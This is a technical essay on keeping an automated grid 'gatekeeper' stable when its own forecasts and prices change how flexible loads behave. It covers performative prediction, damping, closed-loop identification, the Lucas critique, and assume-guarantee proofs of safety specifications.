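The gain of this loop is the price elasticity of demand divided by the elasticity of supply. These are the percentages by which demand falls and output rises when the price rises by 1%. If they are 0.4 and 0.5, and the price starts 10% above the level at which the market would balance, demand falls by about 4%. The system operator plans for 4% less output, which is cheaper to produce, so the next price is about 8% too low. The one after is 6.4% too high, and the error dies away because the gain, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, is less than 1. If the demand elasticity were 0.6, the gain would be 1.2, and a 10% error would grow to 12% and then 14.4%.

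Roozbehani and colleagues proved that prices settle if the largest value of this ratio across all prices is below 1. With the simplest cost and demand curves, prices diverge once the ratio passes 1, but with other curves they can settle even when its largest value is above 1. In one of their examples the largest value is 2, yet the market is stable if enough demand does not respond to price, because the ratio comes near 2 only at very low prices, far from the market's equilibrium. Inelastic demand stabilizes prices, so a few customers on real-time prices pose little danger. The danger grows as more customers join and as batteries and automatic controls make each of them more responsive.

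Prices can still be volatile when the ratio is below 1. Random changes in demand keep disturbing the price, and the proven upper limit on the resulting volatility grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. In a simulated day with prices updated every five minutes and most demand responsive, prices were about 51 times as volatile as when consumers did not see them. With a larger share of fixed demand and a different set of curves, demand was 2.3 times as volatile.

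### Retraining a model on its own effects

Engineers often deal with changing behaviour by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the data that arises under it, find the model that would have done best on that data, and deploy that one instead. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original paper on performative prediction, proved that this converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

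- *ε* is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most *ε*. The authors measure this by the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as a heap of soil and counts the least work needed to reshape it into another.
- *γ* is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. A large *γ* holds the best model in place, so that a small change in the data barely moves it.
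- *β* is the smoothness of the loss, a limit on how quickly its slope changes when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so this ratio is the loop gain. For the ten-site line, if the parameter is the published forecast and the loss is its squared error, then *β* and *γ* are both 2 and *ε* is the steepness of the response map. The theorem therefore requires a steepness below 1, which matches the direct calculation.

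The theorem also gives an upper limit on the number of rounds needed. Reducing an initial error of 25 MW to 1 MW takes at most 7 rounds at a gain of 0.5, 33 at 0.9 and 322 at 0.99. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the result as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 theorem on public forecasts, because it provides a way to reach a stable point as well as a proof that one exists.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however weakly the system responds. Suppose a gatekeeper chooses what share of flexible load to admit, and every admitted megawatt brings the same small net benefit or net cost. The best choice is to admit everything if there is a benefit and nothing if there is a cost. If full admission turns the benefit into a very slight cost, and full refusal turns it back, retraining will switch between the two extremes for ever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove this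 with an equivalent example, and show that retraining can also fail when the loss is not smooth or when *ε* reaches *γ*/*β*.

The condition that guarantees convergence can be stricter than a particular system needs. In one simulation, a bank repeatedly retrained a credit-scoring model on 18,357 real records while applicants altered three features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A slower method, which adjusted the model by one small step per round, converged for weak responses even though none of the response strengths tested met the condition proven to guarantee convergence for that method.

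A weak response also keeps the stable model close to the best one. The distance between them is at most 2*L_zε*/*γ*, where *L_z* is how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is loose when *L_z* is large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the stable model can be the worst one available, as in the case described earlier, even when the loss is strongly convex.

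### What the two theorems assume

The pricing theorem applies to a single price, set at the cost of extra output, in a market with smooth supply and demand curves. It also assumes that no line is ever congested, so it fits poorly with a gatekeeper whose job is to prevent congestion. But the gain it uses is a ratio of percentages that economists already know how to estimate.

The retraining theorem can apply to a model with thousands of parameters, and it doesn't require an explanation of why people respond. But *ε* cannot be read from a supply curve, and its value depends on the units of the parameters, so an *ε* of 0.8 is not comparable to an elasticity ratio of 0.8. The basic version of the theorem also assumes unlimited data from every round, and the condition proved for finite samples is twice as strict.

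Both theorems assume a single decision-maker and people who react within one round, in the same way each time. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes earlier work on several decision-makers who share one population, such as competing navigation apps. In that work, convergence required the square root of the sum of the squared gains to be below 1. Four neighbouring gatekeepers with a gain of 0.5 each would just miss that condition, with a value of exactly 1, although any of them would meet it alone.

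### Loads that respond late, or only to high prices

Real loads may not respond within one round. *Dynamic Modeling of Price Responsive Demand in Real-time Electricity Market* (An, Kumar and Xie, 2016) examined 15-minute readings from January to September 2008 for a commercial or industrial customer in Houston that bought power at the wholesale price. Prices exceeded about $144 per MWh only 5% of the time, and below that level they explained less than 0.1% of the variation in the customer's load. When the price rose above that level, the load fell 45 minutes to two and a half hours later and then recovered.

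Price spikes usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so the customer often cut its load after the high price had passed. An and colleagues argue that this could be rational. During peak hours one spike made another more likely, and a customer that cannot react quickly benefits from reducing its load in case another follows.

A delay causes trouble when the gatekeeper acts again before its last action has taken effect. In the example of the 100 MW line, suppose eight sites are running and the load is 110 MW. The gatekeeper raises the price by one notch every 15 minutes while the line is over its limit, and each notch causes one site to stop 75 minutes later. Two notches would be enough. But by the time the first site stops, the gatekeeper has raised the price five times, and it does so again because the load is still 105 MW. Six sites eventually stop, and the load falls to 80 MW. If the gatekeeper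 then lowers the price in the same way, it will overshoot in the other direction.

If it waited 75 minutes after each notch to see the effect, the load would stop at 100 MW as intended, but the overload would last two and a half hours. An and colleagues conclude that changing prices more often is not always better, and that a given kind of load may have a best frequency.

On an ordinary day, when prices stay below the threshold, this customer would appear not to respond to them, and a gatekeeper that measured its response then would estimate a gain close to zero. In a shortage, when prices pass the threshold, the gain could be high. These records are from one anonymous customer in 2008, and modern software can respond much faster, as the London data centre trial showed. A line with both fast and slow sites would respond twice to the same signal, first from the fast sites and then from the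 slow ones.

### Smaller steps

The simplest remedy for oscillation is *damping*, which means moving only part of the way towards each new observation. The gatekeeper gives the observation a weight *w* and publishes

(1 − *w*)*L* + *wR*(*L*).

Each update now multiplies the error by 1 − *w*(1 − *s*) instead of *s*. With a slope of −1 and a weight of one half, this factor is zero, which is why averaging reached 95 MW in one step. With a slope of −1.5 and the same weight, it is −0.25, so forecasts that diverged without averaging now settle quickly.

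The right weight depends on the slope. If the slope were −4, a weight of one half would multiply the error by −1.5, and the error would shrink only with weights below 0.4. A gatekeeper that does not know the slope can choose a very small weight to be safe, but its forecast will then correct slowly. Suppose the forecast is 95 MW when firm load suddenly rises from 70 to 80 MW. The total load becomes 105 MW, and the consistent forecast is now 100 MW.

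With no damping, the gatekeeper publishes 105 MW. The load falls to 95 MW, but an hour later it is back at 105 MW. With a weight of one half, the gatekeeper publishes 100 MW and the overload ends after a single update. With a weight of one tenth, the overload shrinks by a fifth with each update, from 5 MW to 4 and then 3.2. It takes eight updates to fall below 1 MW, or eight hours if the gatekeeper forecasts hourly.

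Damping can't make the forecast settle when the slope is above 1, because the factor 1 − *w*(1 − *s*) is then greater than 1 for every positive weight. Smaller steps only make the forecast diverge more slowly. This helps to explain why Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, found that repeated small training steps lose their guarantee at the same point as full retraining, when *ε* reaches *γ*/*β*. That limit is stricter than necessary for the line with a slope of −1, where small steps still work beyond it. But *ε* measures only the size of the response, not its direction, so a general guarantee also has to cover responses that reinforce the forecast.

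Damping can also fail when the response is nonlinear. Roozbehani and colleagues simulated replacing the last observed demand with weighted averages of past demand. Prices that started near the balance point could settle at elasticity ratios of up to about 3, but above 1.05 averaging could not make them settle from every starting price. A gatekeeper's decisions may therefore begin to oscillate after a large shock, even if damping its forecasts has worked for months, because the shock moves the system to a steeper part of the response curve.

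### Averaging over the whole past

A gatekeeper can avoid choosing a weight by publishing the average of every load it has seen. The weight on each new observation is then one half after two hours, one third after three, and so on. Eventually it is small enough for the published average to settle, however steep the negative slope.

Farina and Perdomo proved a much more general version. Engineers retrain on all the data collected so far, not just the latest, and then pick at random among all the models they have deployed. On average, no single model would have done better on the data this mixture produces. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so it covers thresholds and also responses that depend on the whole history of past models. The random choice matters because a single stable model may not exist. Even where one does, Farina and Perdomo report that finding it is PPAD-complete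 when *εβ*/*γ* is above 1, which puts it in a class of fixed-point problems with no known fast general method.

This is a strong result about models, but it does not guarantee that the power line stays within its limit. With the ten identical sites, the average of past loads settles at 100 MW, while the load keeps jumping between 70 and 120 MW and overloads the line as often as it did under the randomised forecast. The forecast is stable only in the sense that no other fixed forecast would have had a smaller squared error.

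The method also takes many rounds. For a strongly convex loss, the proven bound on the error after *T* rounds is proportional to (log *T* + 1)/*T*, so going from 100 rounds to 1,000 cuts the bound to about a seventh. With daily retraining, 1,000 rounds take almost three years.

In an emergency, a long memory is worse than a small fixed weight. Suppose the gatekeeper has averaged 100 hours of loads at 95 MW when the firm load rises by 10 MW as before. Its next forecast moves by only 0.1 MW, and the 5 MW overload takes 42 hours to halve. Engineers could discard the old data after a shock, but the gatekeeper would first have to detect the shock, and the shorter memory would bring back the large early steps.

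### Updating on measured responses

*Online feedback optimisation* replaces the forecast with a measurement. The controller sets a price, measures the load that results, and adjusts the price in the direction that should improve matters. For a single price *p*, the update could be

*p*′ = *p* − *ηĥe*,

where *e* is the measured overload, *ĥ* is the estimated change in load when the price rises by £1, and *η* sets the size of the step. Let the line be 10 MW over its limit, let *ĥ* be −2.5 MW, and let *η* be 0.08. The price goes up by £2. If the estimate is right, the load falls by 5 MW and half the overload remains for the next update. If the sites are really twice as responsive, the same £2 clears the whole overload. The updates diverge only if the sites are more than four times as responsive as estimated. The method still needs to know roughly how the sites respond, but it tolerates large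 mistakes.

*Load Management of Distribution Systems via Online Dynamic Pricing* (Yu, He and colleagues, May 2026) tested this approach on a simulated workplace with 336 electric cars. Once a day the controller publishes 96 prices, one for each quarter of an hour. The cars choose the cheapest charging plan that meets their needs, and the controller observes only their total load. It uses day-to-day changes to estimate how the price in each quarter-hour affects the load in every other, so it can predict that a higher price at nine o'clock will push some charging to ten. It also adds small random variations to the prices so that it keeps learning.

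Over the last two weeks of a 121-day simulation, the average daily peak was 466 kW with the feedback controller, compared with 624 kW under an ordinary time-varying tariff. A benchmark with full information about every car's needs reached 407 kW. Yu and colleagues then shifted all the charging times by 15 minutes without giving either method this information. The benchmark's peak rose to 543 kW because its prices were fixed in advance, while the feedback controller adapted and held its peak to 498 kW.

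They also proved that the prices converge, but for a smoothed version of the problem and with steps that shrink over time. The simulation used the original version and a small constant step, so the proof does not directly cover it. The simulated cars also follow prices perfectly, and the same fleet arrives every working day. Real drivers would be less predictable, although the method's tolerance for a wrong estimate suggests that it could handle some unpredictability.

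The controller adapts slowly because it learns from only one response a day, and the authors accept that it needs more real days to find good prices than a method with full information. If a transformer fails at noon, the controller cannot change its prices until the following day. More frequent updates would help only if the cars responded within the shorter interval. Otherwise, the gatekeeper would again raise the price six times when two would be enough.

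Every remedy slows the response to a sudden change, so a gatekeeper needs a separate way to act in an emergency, such as ordering sites to stop or falling back on the cap of six. An enforced cut works at once and does not depend on the loop gain. But the gatekeeper must record how much load its orders removed. Otherwise, in its slower updates, it will count the drop as the sites' own response to the forecast, and the next forecast will be too low.

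## Measuring how strongly the system responds

The examples so far took the slope of the response map as given. A real gatekeeper has to estimate it before anyone can check a stability condition or choose a safety margin. The obvious source is the gatekeeper's own records of prices, verdicts and loads, which are plentiful but often misleading.

### Decisions that follow the load

Suppose each £1 added to the price cuts the load on the line by 2.5 MW. In a mild hour the load is 90 MW and the gatekeeper adds nothing to the price. In a hot hour the load would be 115 MW, so the gatekeeper adds £4, which cuts the load to 105 MW. An analyst comparing the two hours sees the price rise by £4 and the load by 15 MW, and concludes that each £1 *raises* the load by 3.75 MW. If the gatekeeper had added £10 in the hot hour, the load would have been 90 MW in both hours and the price would have appeared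 to have no effect.

Control engineers call estimating a system while a controller acts on it *closed-loop identification*. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) explain in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* that feedback makes the controller's inputs correlate with unmeasured disturbances. Here, the heat affects both the price and the load. Recording the temperature would help, but engineers can't record every disturbance. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that methods that fit outputs directly to inputs may need a correct model of the disturbances to avoid the bias this correlation causes.

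The alternative is to add a test signal that has nothing to do with the disturbances and see what follows from it. Good control makes this harder too. In Abdalmoaty and Smith's analysis, which assumes a linear system and little noise, the variance of the estimate is roughly

|*H*|²/|*SR*|²,

where *H* describes the disturbances, *R* is the test signal and *S* is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after the controller has reacted. A controller that removes 90% of each disturbance has *S* = 0.1, which makes the variance 100 times as large as with no control. The controller suppresses the test signal along with everything else, so engineers would need a signal ten times as strong to recover the lost accuracy.

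### Sites that never got permission

Suppose 100 flexible sites apply for permission to run and the gatekeeper admits 40. When it forecasts a busy hour, the admitted sites cut their load by an average of 2 MW each, or 80 MW in total. If the other 60 behaved the same way, admitting all 100 would give a cut of 200 MW. But the gatekeeper picked the 40 because they looked steady, so the rest may react more sharply. If each site can cut anything from 0 to 5 MW, we can conclude from the records only that the total cut would be between 80 and 380 MW.

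Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of an invented lender whose applicants would all repay, but 90% of them belong to a group that the lender's model refuses. Retraining on accepted applicants pushes the model as far as it can go towards favouring the group it already accepts, although the best available model would treat the two groups alike. This happens even though the applicants never react to the model, and reflexivity adds to the problem.

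A neighbouring gatekeeper with different rules may have admitted some of the sites that this one refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such disagreements to recover missing outcomes, but this does not work for a type of site that every gatekeeper refuses. If a control-room engineer overrules the gatekeeper after an unrecorded phone call, admitted and refused sites may also differ in ways that the data does not contain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers in that situation, unless it adds further assumptions.

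### The Lucas critique

A correct estimate can become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose a gatekeeper adds £10 to the price on about one day in twenty, and the load falls by 10 MW each time. The sites postpone 8 MW of work until the next day and cancel 2 MW that isn't worth the extra cost. Engineers then decide to charge the £10 every day and expect to save 10 MW. The sites cut only 2 MW, because there is no longer a cheaper day to wait for.

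The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument in 1976. The equations in an economic model describe what people choose to do given what they expect, and what they expect depends on policy. A change of policy therefore changes the equations. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote the economy's next state as

*y*′ = *F*(*y*, *x*, *θ*(*λ*), *ε*),

where *y* is the present state, *x* the policy measures and other outside influences, *ε* random shocks, and *λ* the rule that generates *x*. The behavioural parameters *θ* depend on *λ*. Records from one policy reveal *θ* for that policy alone, whereas anyone choosing between policies needs to know how *θ* varies.

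Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Economists had estimated the credit's effect by assuming that firms took every tax change to be permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year will hurry to invest before it does. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, a credit that comes often and never lasts has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one has about 4.5 times the effect. Lucas acknowledged that slower adjustment by firms would probably reduce this last figure somewhat.

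Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a model can predict how people will respond to a new rule. Lucas accepted that the models of the time predicted the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors. A gatekeeper that retrains every week might likewise predict tomorrow's load accurately and still be wrong about the effects of a new rule. Lucas thought responses were easier to predict when a policy followed a settled rule that people understood, and concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must be open with them about policy. This is a reason for a gatekeeper to publish its rule, although a published rule is also easier to exploit.

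### Price response in Texas

Measurements from Texas show how much the response can vary under a single set of market rules. The Houston customer described earlier hardly reacted to moderate prices. An and colleagues could not fit one linear model to all prices. In their model of the early afternoon after price spikes, price explained about 27% of the variation that the customer's past load did not explain.

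Bitcoin miners, who run warehouses of computers to earn cryptocurrency, are a much larger flexible load. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (Majumder, 2026) studied their hourly consumption in three zones of the Texas grid during 2021 and 2022. *Hashprice* is the revenue a miner can expect per unit of computing power. A computer is worth running while that revenue exceeds its electricity cost.

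Electricity prices and mining loads affect each other, so a simple comparison would have closed-loop bias. Majumder used wind power and the price of Bitcoin as *instruments*, which are outside influences on electricity prices and mining revenue. Wind lowers the electricity price, and if it affects mining in no other way, the changes in load that follow the wind show how miners respond to price. A miner with a contract to use surplus wind power would violate that assumption.

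The miners ran at close to full capacity while electricity was cheap and began to switch off above a threshold price, which rose with hashprice. Above that threshold, their response depended heavily on revenue.

| Hashprice | Price elasticity of mining load | Cut from 1,000 MW if the price rises by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Low (25th percentile) | about −0.5 | 50 MW |
| Median | about −0.3 | 30 MW |
| High (75th percentile) | close to 0 | almost nothing |

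The estimated elasticity also depended on which hours were included. At the same reference price and revenue, it was −0.12 over all hours, −0.30 in a sample matched on forecasts of demand and renewable output, and −0.05 in the hours left out of that sample. A gatekeeper that used the figure for all hours would underestimate the response by more than half in the matched conditions, which include most of the summer afternoons when the grid is under strain.

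Miners also respond to a charge that doesn't appear in the hourly price. Large consumers in Texas pay for the transmission network according to their load at the moments of peak demand from June to September. In *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024) estimate that a 500 MW firm running at full load at those moments would pay almost $30 million a year. They found that miners cut their load as strongly in June, August and September as in July, although day-ahead prices were not especially high. Majumder later estimated that miners reduced their load on summer afternoons by about 9% in 2021 and 39% in 2022. The extra reduction in 2022 shrinks once the model accounts for electricity prices and hashprice.

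The 2024 study found no direct link between short-term movements in Bitcoin's price and miners' daily consumption. This is compatible with the later result. If miners run at full capacity in most hours, higher revenue barely changes their daily total, but it can determine whether they switch off in the few expensive hours.

### Small random variations

A gatekeeper can separate the effect of its decisions from that of the weather by varying the decisions slightly at random. Suppose a coin toss each hour determines whether it adds £1 to its usual price or takes £1 off. Hot hours are equally likely to get the increase or the reduction, so the 5 MW difference in average load between the two groups of hours is due to the price alone.

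The drawback is that the measurement is slow. If other causes make the hourly load vary with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and the hours are independent, measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.5 MW takes 1,600 hours, or 67 days. With variations of 10p instead of £1, the same relative precision would take 160,000 hours, or 18 years.

Random approvals can fill in the missing outcomes of refused sites. If the gatekeeper admits six of the 60 refused sites at random and they cut an average of 4 MW each, the best estimate for all 100 sites becomes 320 MW, although six is a small sample. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same kind of case, the data generally cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics it is based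 on. Randomness in the predictions separates the two effects, provided someone recorded the predictions. Rounding can also separate them, because two nearly identical sites may get different verdicts if they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff.

Varying the price site by site gives more data than varying it for everyone at once, but it largely misses how sites respond to a busier line. Suppose a £1 discount would lead the sites to add 6 MW in total if they expected the line to be no busier than usual. If all of them get the discount, the line fills up, and each extra megawatt they expect makes them hold back half a megawatt. The total increase *x* then satisfies *x* = 6 − *x*/2, so it is 4 MW. An experiment on a few sites would barely change how busy the line is, so scaling up its result would predict about 6 MW.

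In *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, Wager and Xu (2019) give each supplier in a large market a slightly different random payment, measure the individual responses, and use a model of the market to work out what would happen if every payment changed. The model can be simple when participants affect one another only through a few totals, such as the load on a line. The result is the slope at the present policy, which is enough to choose the next small change.

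Small random variations provide little evidence about policies far from the current one. In Texas, varying the price by a few dollars around $40 would have revealed almost nothing about behaviour above $144. Small variations also wouldn't reveal slow responses, since nobody buys a generator because the price was £1 higher in randomly chosen hours.

### Staggered introduction

A new rule can start in one region while another region keeps the old rule. Suppose the load in the north falls from 100 to 90 MW after the new rule starts there, while the load in the south falls from 100 to 96 MW because of mild weather. The usual calculation subtracts the south's 4 MW fall from the north's 10 MW fall and attributes the remaining 6 MW to the rule.

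This estimate is right if both regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount and neither affects the other. But northern firms may have moved 2 MW of work south. In that case, the southern load would have been 94 MW without that work, so the weather lowered the load by 6 MW in each region. The rule would then have cut the northern load by 4 MW and the total load by only 2 MW, a third of the estimate.

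Staggering the rule across regions allows a test of a large change and gives firms time to adapt to it. But to capture responses that take years, such as where firms build data centres, the second region would have to wait years for the rule, and firms might delay projects there because they know it is coming. There are also few regions to compare. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has at most 100 independent observations if it varies its policy by country. A national grid might have five or six regions.

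### Models of operators' incentives

Engineers can predict responses to an untried policy by modelling what operators want. If a site runs when power costs £40 or £60 per MWh but stops at £90 and £120, its operator probably values power at between £60 and £90 per MWh. The model then predicts that the site will stop at £300, a price it has never faced.

Saez-Gallego and Morales (2016), in *Short-term Forecasting of Price-responsive Loads Using Inverse Optimization*, automated this reasoning for a group of simulated buildings with heat pumps. Their method uses prices and total load to infer how much the occupants value power and the minimum and maximum they can use. They note that the model may misdescribe the consumers' problem, consumers may not make the best choice, and the meters may be wrong. They accept such failures because they choose the values that forecast best, whether or not those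 are the consumers' real preferences. That is reasonable for predicting tomorrow's load, but Lucas's objection applies when someone uses the same values to judge a new policy.

A model of incentives also covers only the options its designers thought of. The site that stops at £300 might instead buy a diesel generator, and its past choices between running and stopping would not show that.

### Deliberately high bounds

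Engineers who cannot estimate a response can assume the largest one possible, but that bound is difficult to justify. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that applicants with similar characteristics have similar chances of repaying, so the outcomes of accepted applicants limit what refused ones could have done. In their lending simulation, this narrowed the average range for refused applicants from 0–100% to about 16–24%. But the method requires a limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change from one applicant to the next, which cannot be determined from data on accepted applicants alone. When they deliberately set this limit 50% too low, the resulting models came closer to the correct one even though the bounds were no longer guaranteed to hold, so good results in a trial are weak evidence that a bound is valid.

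Physical limits are easier to defend, but they only bound the size of a response, not its steepness. Ten 5 MW sites can never change the load by more than 50 MW, but if they are identical, they may all switch when the forecast changes by 1 MW, which is a slope of −50. Stability depends on the slope, so engineers also need to limit how many sites can switch at once. The gatekeeper could enforce this limit by staggering the sites' start times.

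A high bound on the response is cautious only when the response is a danger. If the gatekeeper relies on the response to relieve an overload, it is more cautious to assume a weak one. For Bitcoin miners in a month of high revenue, the assumed response would be close to zero.

### Experiments on a live grid

System operators already experiment on working grids to measure physical behaviour. *Use of the WECC WAMS in Wide Area Probing Tests* describes tests on the western North American grid in which engineers varied the power on a large direct-current link by up to 20 MW in each direction. This roughly doubled the grid's natural background noise and gave precise measurements with negligible interference. The older method was to switch on a 1,400 MW braking resistor. A test plan by the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), which runs much of the transmission network in the US Pacific Northwest,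 includes both methods. Under the plan, other operators receive notice the day before, and there is a dispatcher to contact if conditions look abnormal.

Firms are harder to probe than power lines. A line responds to 20 MW whether or not anyone notices, but a firm has no reason to change its plans for a signal it can't distinguish from noise. Experiments large enough to change a firm's behaviour are also more likely to cause an overload.

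One compromise is to randomise only among decisions that are already safe. On the 100 MW line, the gatekeeper can admit any six of the ten sites, so it can pick a different six each week and learn how each site behaves, but not what happens when seven are admitted.

Simulators have no such limit and put no real customers at risk. *Modeling and Analysis of Utilizing Cryptocurrency Mining for Demand Flexibility* (2022) added mining loads of various sizes to a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 connection points, and found that their effect on prices depended heavily on their size, their location and the capacity of nearby lines. But the modellers programmed the simulated miners to maximise profit, so a study like this can show what would happen if miners behaved that way, but not whether they do.

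A gatekeeper's designers could test it in real markets by first varying payments for flexibility at times and places with plenty of spare capacity, where a wrong guess costs money but does not overload a line. Even these tests have limits. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) notes that a platform may be able to make very small changes to individual fees, but that wide price swings for everyone would harm customer experience too much. Behaviour in quiet hours may also differ from behaviour in a shortage, as it did in Texas.

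At some point the gatekeeper has to try the seventh site. It can do so during an hour when firm load is expected to be low, with a switch that disconnects the site within seconds if the load nears 100 MW. The safety of the trial then depends mainly on the switch, which engineers can test beforehand.

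## Proving a guarantee that depends on the gatekeeper's own effects

Once engineers have measured how the sites respond, they have to state exactly what the verifier should prove. One natural choice is that the gatekeeper does no harm compared with having none, but that comparison becomes ambiguous once firms have adapted.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's original thesis compared the AI with a world in which it "did nothing", and Ammann's 2026 version keeps this comparison. In symbols, the requirement is

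P(harm with the AI, and no harm if the AI had done nothing) ≤ *δ*,

where *δ* is the chosen limit. Both worlds have the same weather and the same equipment faults, so a gatekeeper does not fail its specification because a storm brought down a power line.

"Nothing" could mean that the gatekeeper withheld one decision, that engineers switched it off that day, or that nobody ever installed it. Operators adapt to the gatekeeper, so switching it off may not restore the world in which nobody had installed it. The verdict can therefore depend on which of these "nothing" means.

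Suppose a small regional network has ten flexible sites of 5 MW each. Their operators used to own 40 MW of standby generators between them, but the gatekeeper handled every shortage so well that they sold 30 MW. One evening a power station fails and leaves the region 38 MW short. The gatekeeper stops four sites, which saves 20 MW, but exempts a fifth, a cold store. The remaining generators supply 10 MW, and the system operator has to cut off homes to cover the last 8 MW.

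| What the gatekeeper did | Standby generators | Flexible load stopped | Homes lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 10 MW | 20 MW | 8 MW |
| It withheld the exemption | 10 MW | 25 MW | 3 MW |
| Engineers switched it off that day | 10 MW | 0 MW | 28 MW |
| Nobody ever installed it | 40 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |

Assume the system operator always cuts homes off in the same order. Compared with withholding the exemption, the gatekeeper harmed the homes that together used 5 MW. Compared with being switched off that day, it harmed nobody and spared homes that together used 20 MW. Compared with never being installed, it harmed every home that lost power.

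Judging one decision at a time can also miss a large mistake. If the gatekeeper lets eight sites run on the 100 MW line from earlier, the load is 110 MW. Withholding any one approval would still leave it at 105 MW, so by this test no approval caused the overload. If the gatekeeper lets seven run, the load is 105 MW. Withholding any one approval would have prevented this smaller overload, so every approval counts as a cause. Dalrymple and colleagues use a test of this kind in an appendix on harm, though they note that the actual definition of causation is more complicated.

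Comparing outcomes with the gatekeeper to outcomes with it switched off that day makes it look better as the system comes to depend on it. When the operators sold their generators, the loss without the gatekeeper rose from nothing to 28 MW, so even a bad gatekeeper would now look like an improvement. Engineers deciding whether to switch it off tonight still need this comparison, because homes would lose 28 MW if they did.

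The comparison with a world that never had a gatekeeper counts the lost generators, but it requires guessing what operators would have done over several years. They might have sold some of the generators anyway because of their age.

A fixed standard avoids most of this guesswork. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if the outcome is worse than a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default is part of the model, so if it is set as every home keeping its power, operators cannot lower it by selling generators. The specification could also require at least 40 MW of standby generation in the region, which the gatekeeper could enforce as a condition of permission to run. Comparing outcomes with and without a gatekeeper is most useful before installation, when engineers can still measure how the system behaves without one.

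### Promises that depend on each other

Take the simplest fixed standard, that the load on the line never exceeds 100 MW. Firm load is steady at 70 MW. The gatekeeper reads the meter once a minute and, if the load is above 95 MW, blocks new starts until the next reading. This keeps the load within the limit if no more than one site starts between readings.

The operators start one at a time only while the line stays within its limit. After an overload, protective equipment disconnects every site, and the sites all try to restart together.

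The gatekeeper therefore keeps the load within the limit if operators start slowly, and operators start slowly if the load stays within the limit. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* proves each part of a system correct by assuming that the other parts meet their guarantees. Here each party's assumption is the other's guarantee. As pure logic, this is circular and proves neither guarantee, since "if A then B" and "if B then A" are both true when A and B are both false.

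Timing breaks the circle:

1. At the start, four sites are running and the load is 90 MW, which is within the limit.
2. Suppose the load has stayed within the limit up to some reading. The operators' promise then applies, so at most one site starts before the next reading.
3. If the load was 95 MW or less, one more site brings it to at most 100 MW. If it was already 100 MW, the gatekeeper has blocked all starts. Either way, the load is within the limit at the next reading.
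4. By repeating steps 2 and 3, the verifier can prove that the load stays within the limit for as long as both parties keep their promises.

Each promise depends only on what has already happened, so the arrangement can fail only if one party breaks its promise while the other has so far kept its own. The safe start is essential because if the load began at 105 MW, the operators' promise would not apply, and they could all restart at once without breaking it.

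In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy developed this kind of rule for programs that communicate by sending messages. Jonsson and Tsay's *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* describes the central idea: a component must meet its guarantee up to the present step if its environment has met the assumption up to the step before. Misra, Chandy and Smith's *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (1982) proves properties of this kind by induction on the number of messages sent, much as the steps above use induction on the number of meter readings.

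### Two parties who wait for each other

The same reasoning fails for promises that something will eventually happen. Suppose a gatekeeper will approve a data centre once its developer has installed a battery, and the developer will install the battery once the gatekeeper has approved the data centre. Each can wait for the other for ever without breaking its promise, so the battery may never be installed and the data centre may never be approved.

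Abadi and Lamport (1993) explained the difference in *Composing Specifications* by proving that circular reasoning is valid, under suitable conditions, when the parts assume only safety properties about their surroundings. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, whereas a *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two programs that keep copying each other's number, both starting at 0. Each program's number will always be 0 if the other's is, and both do stay at 0. Each number will also eventually become 1 if the other does, yet neither ever changes. An overload happens at a definite moment, so someone must be the first to cause it, but there is no definite moment at which someone fails to build a battery.

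A deadline would make the developer's failure visible but would not end the deadlock. If the developer must install the battery within 30 days of approval, and the approval never comes, the 30 days never start. One of the two has to act without waiting for the other. The gatekeeper could grant a provisional approval that lapses if the battery isn't installed within a year, and could withhold power until the battery works.

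### Operators who predict the overload

The exact wording of a guarantee matters when operators can forecast. In 1993, Abadi and Lamport wrote a component's specification as saying that if the environment always meets an assumption, the component always meets its guarantee. A component could satisfy this even if it broke its guarantee first, as long as the environment broke the assumption later. Their 1995 paper used a stricter form, in which the guarantee must hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

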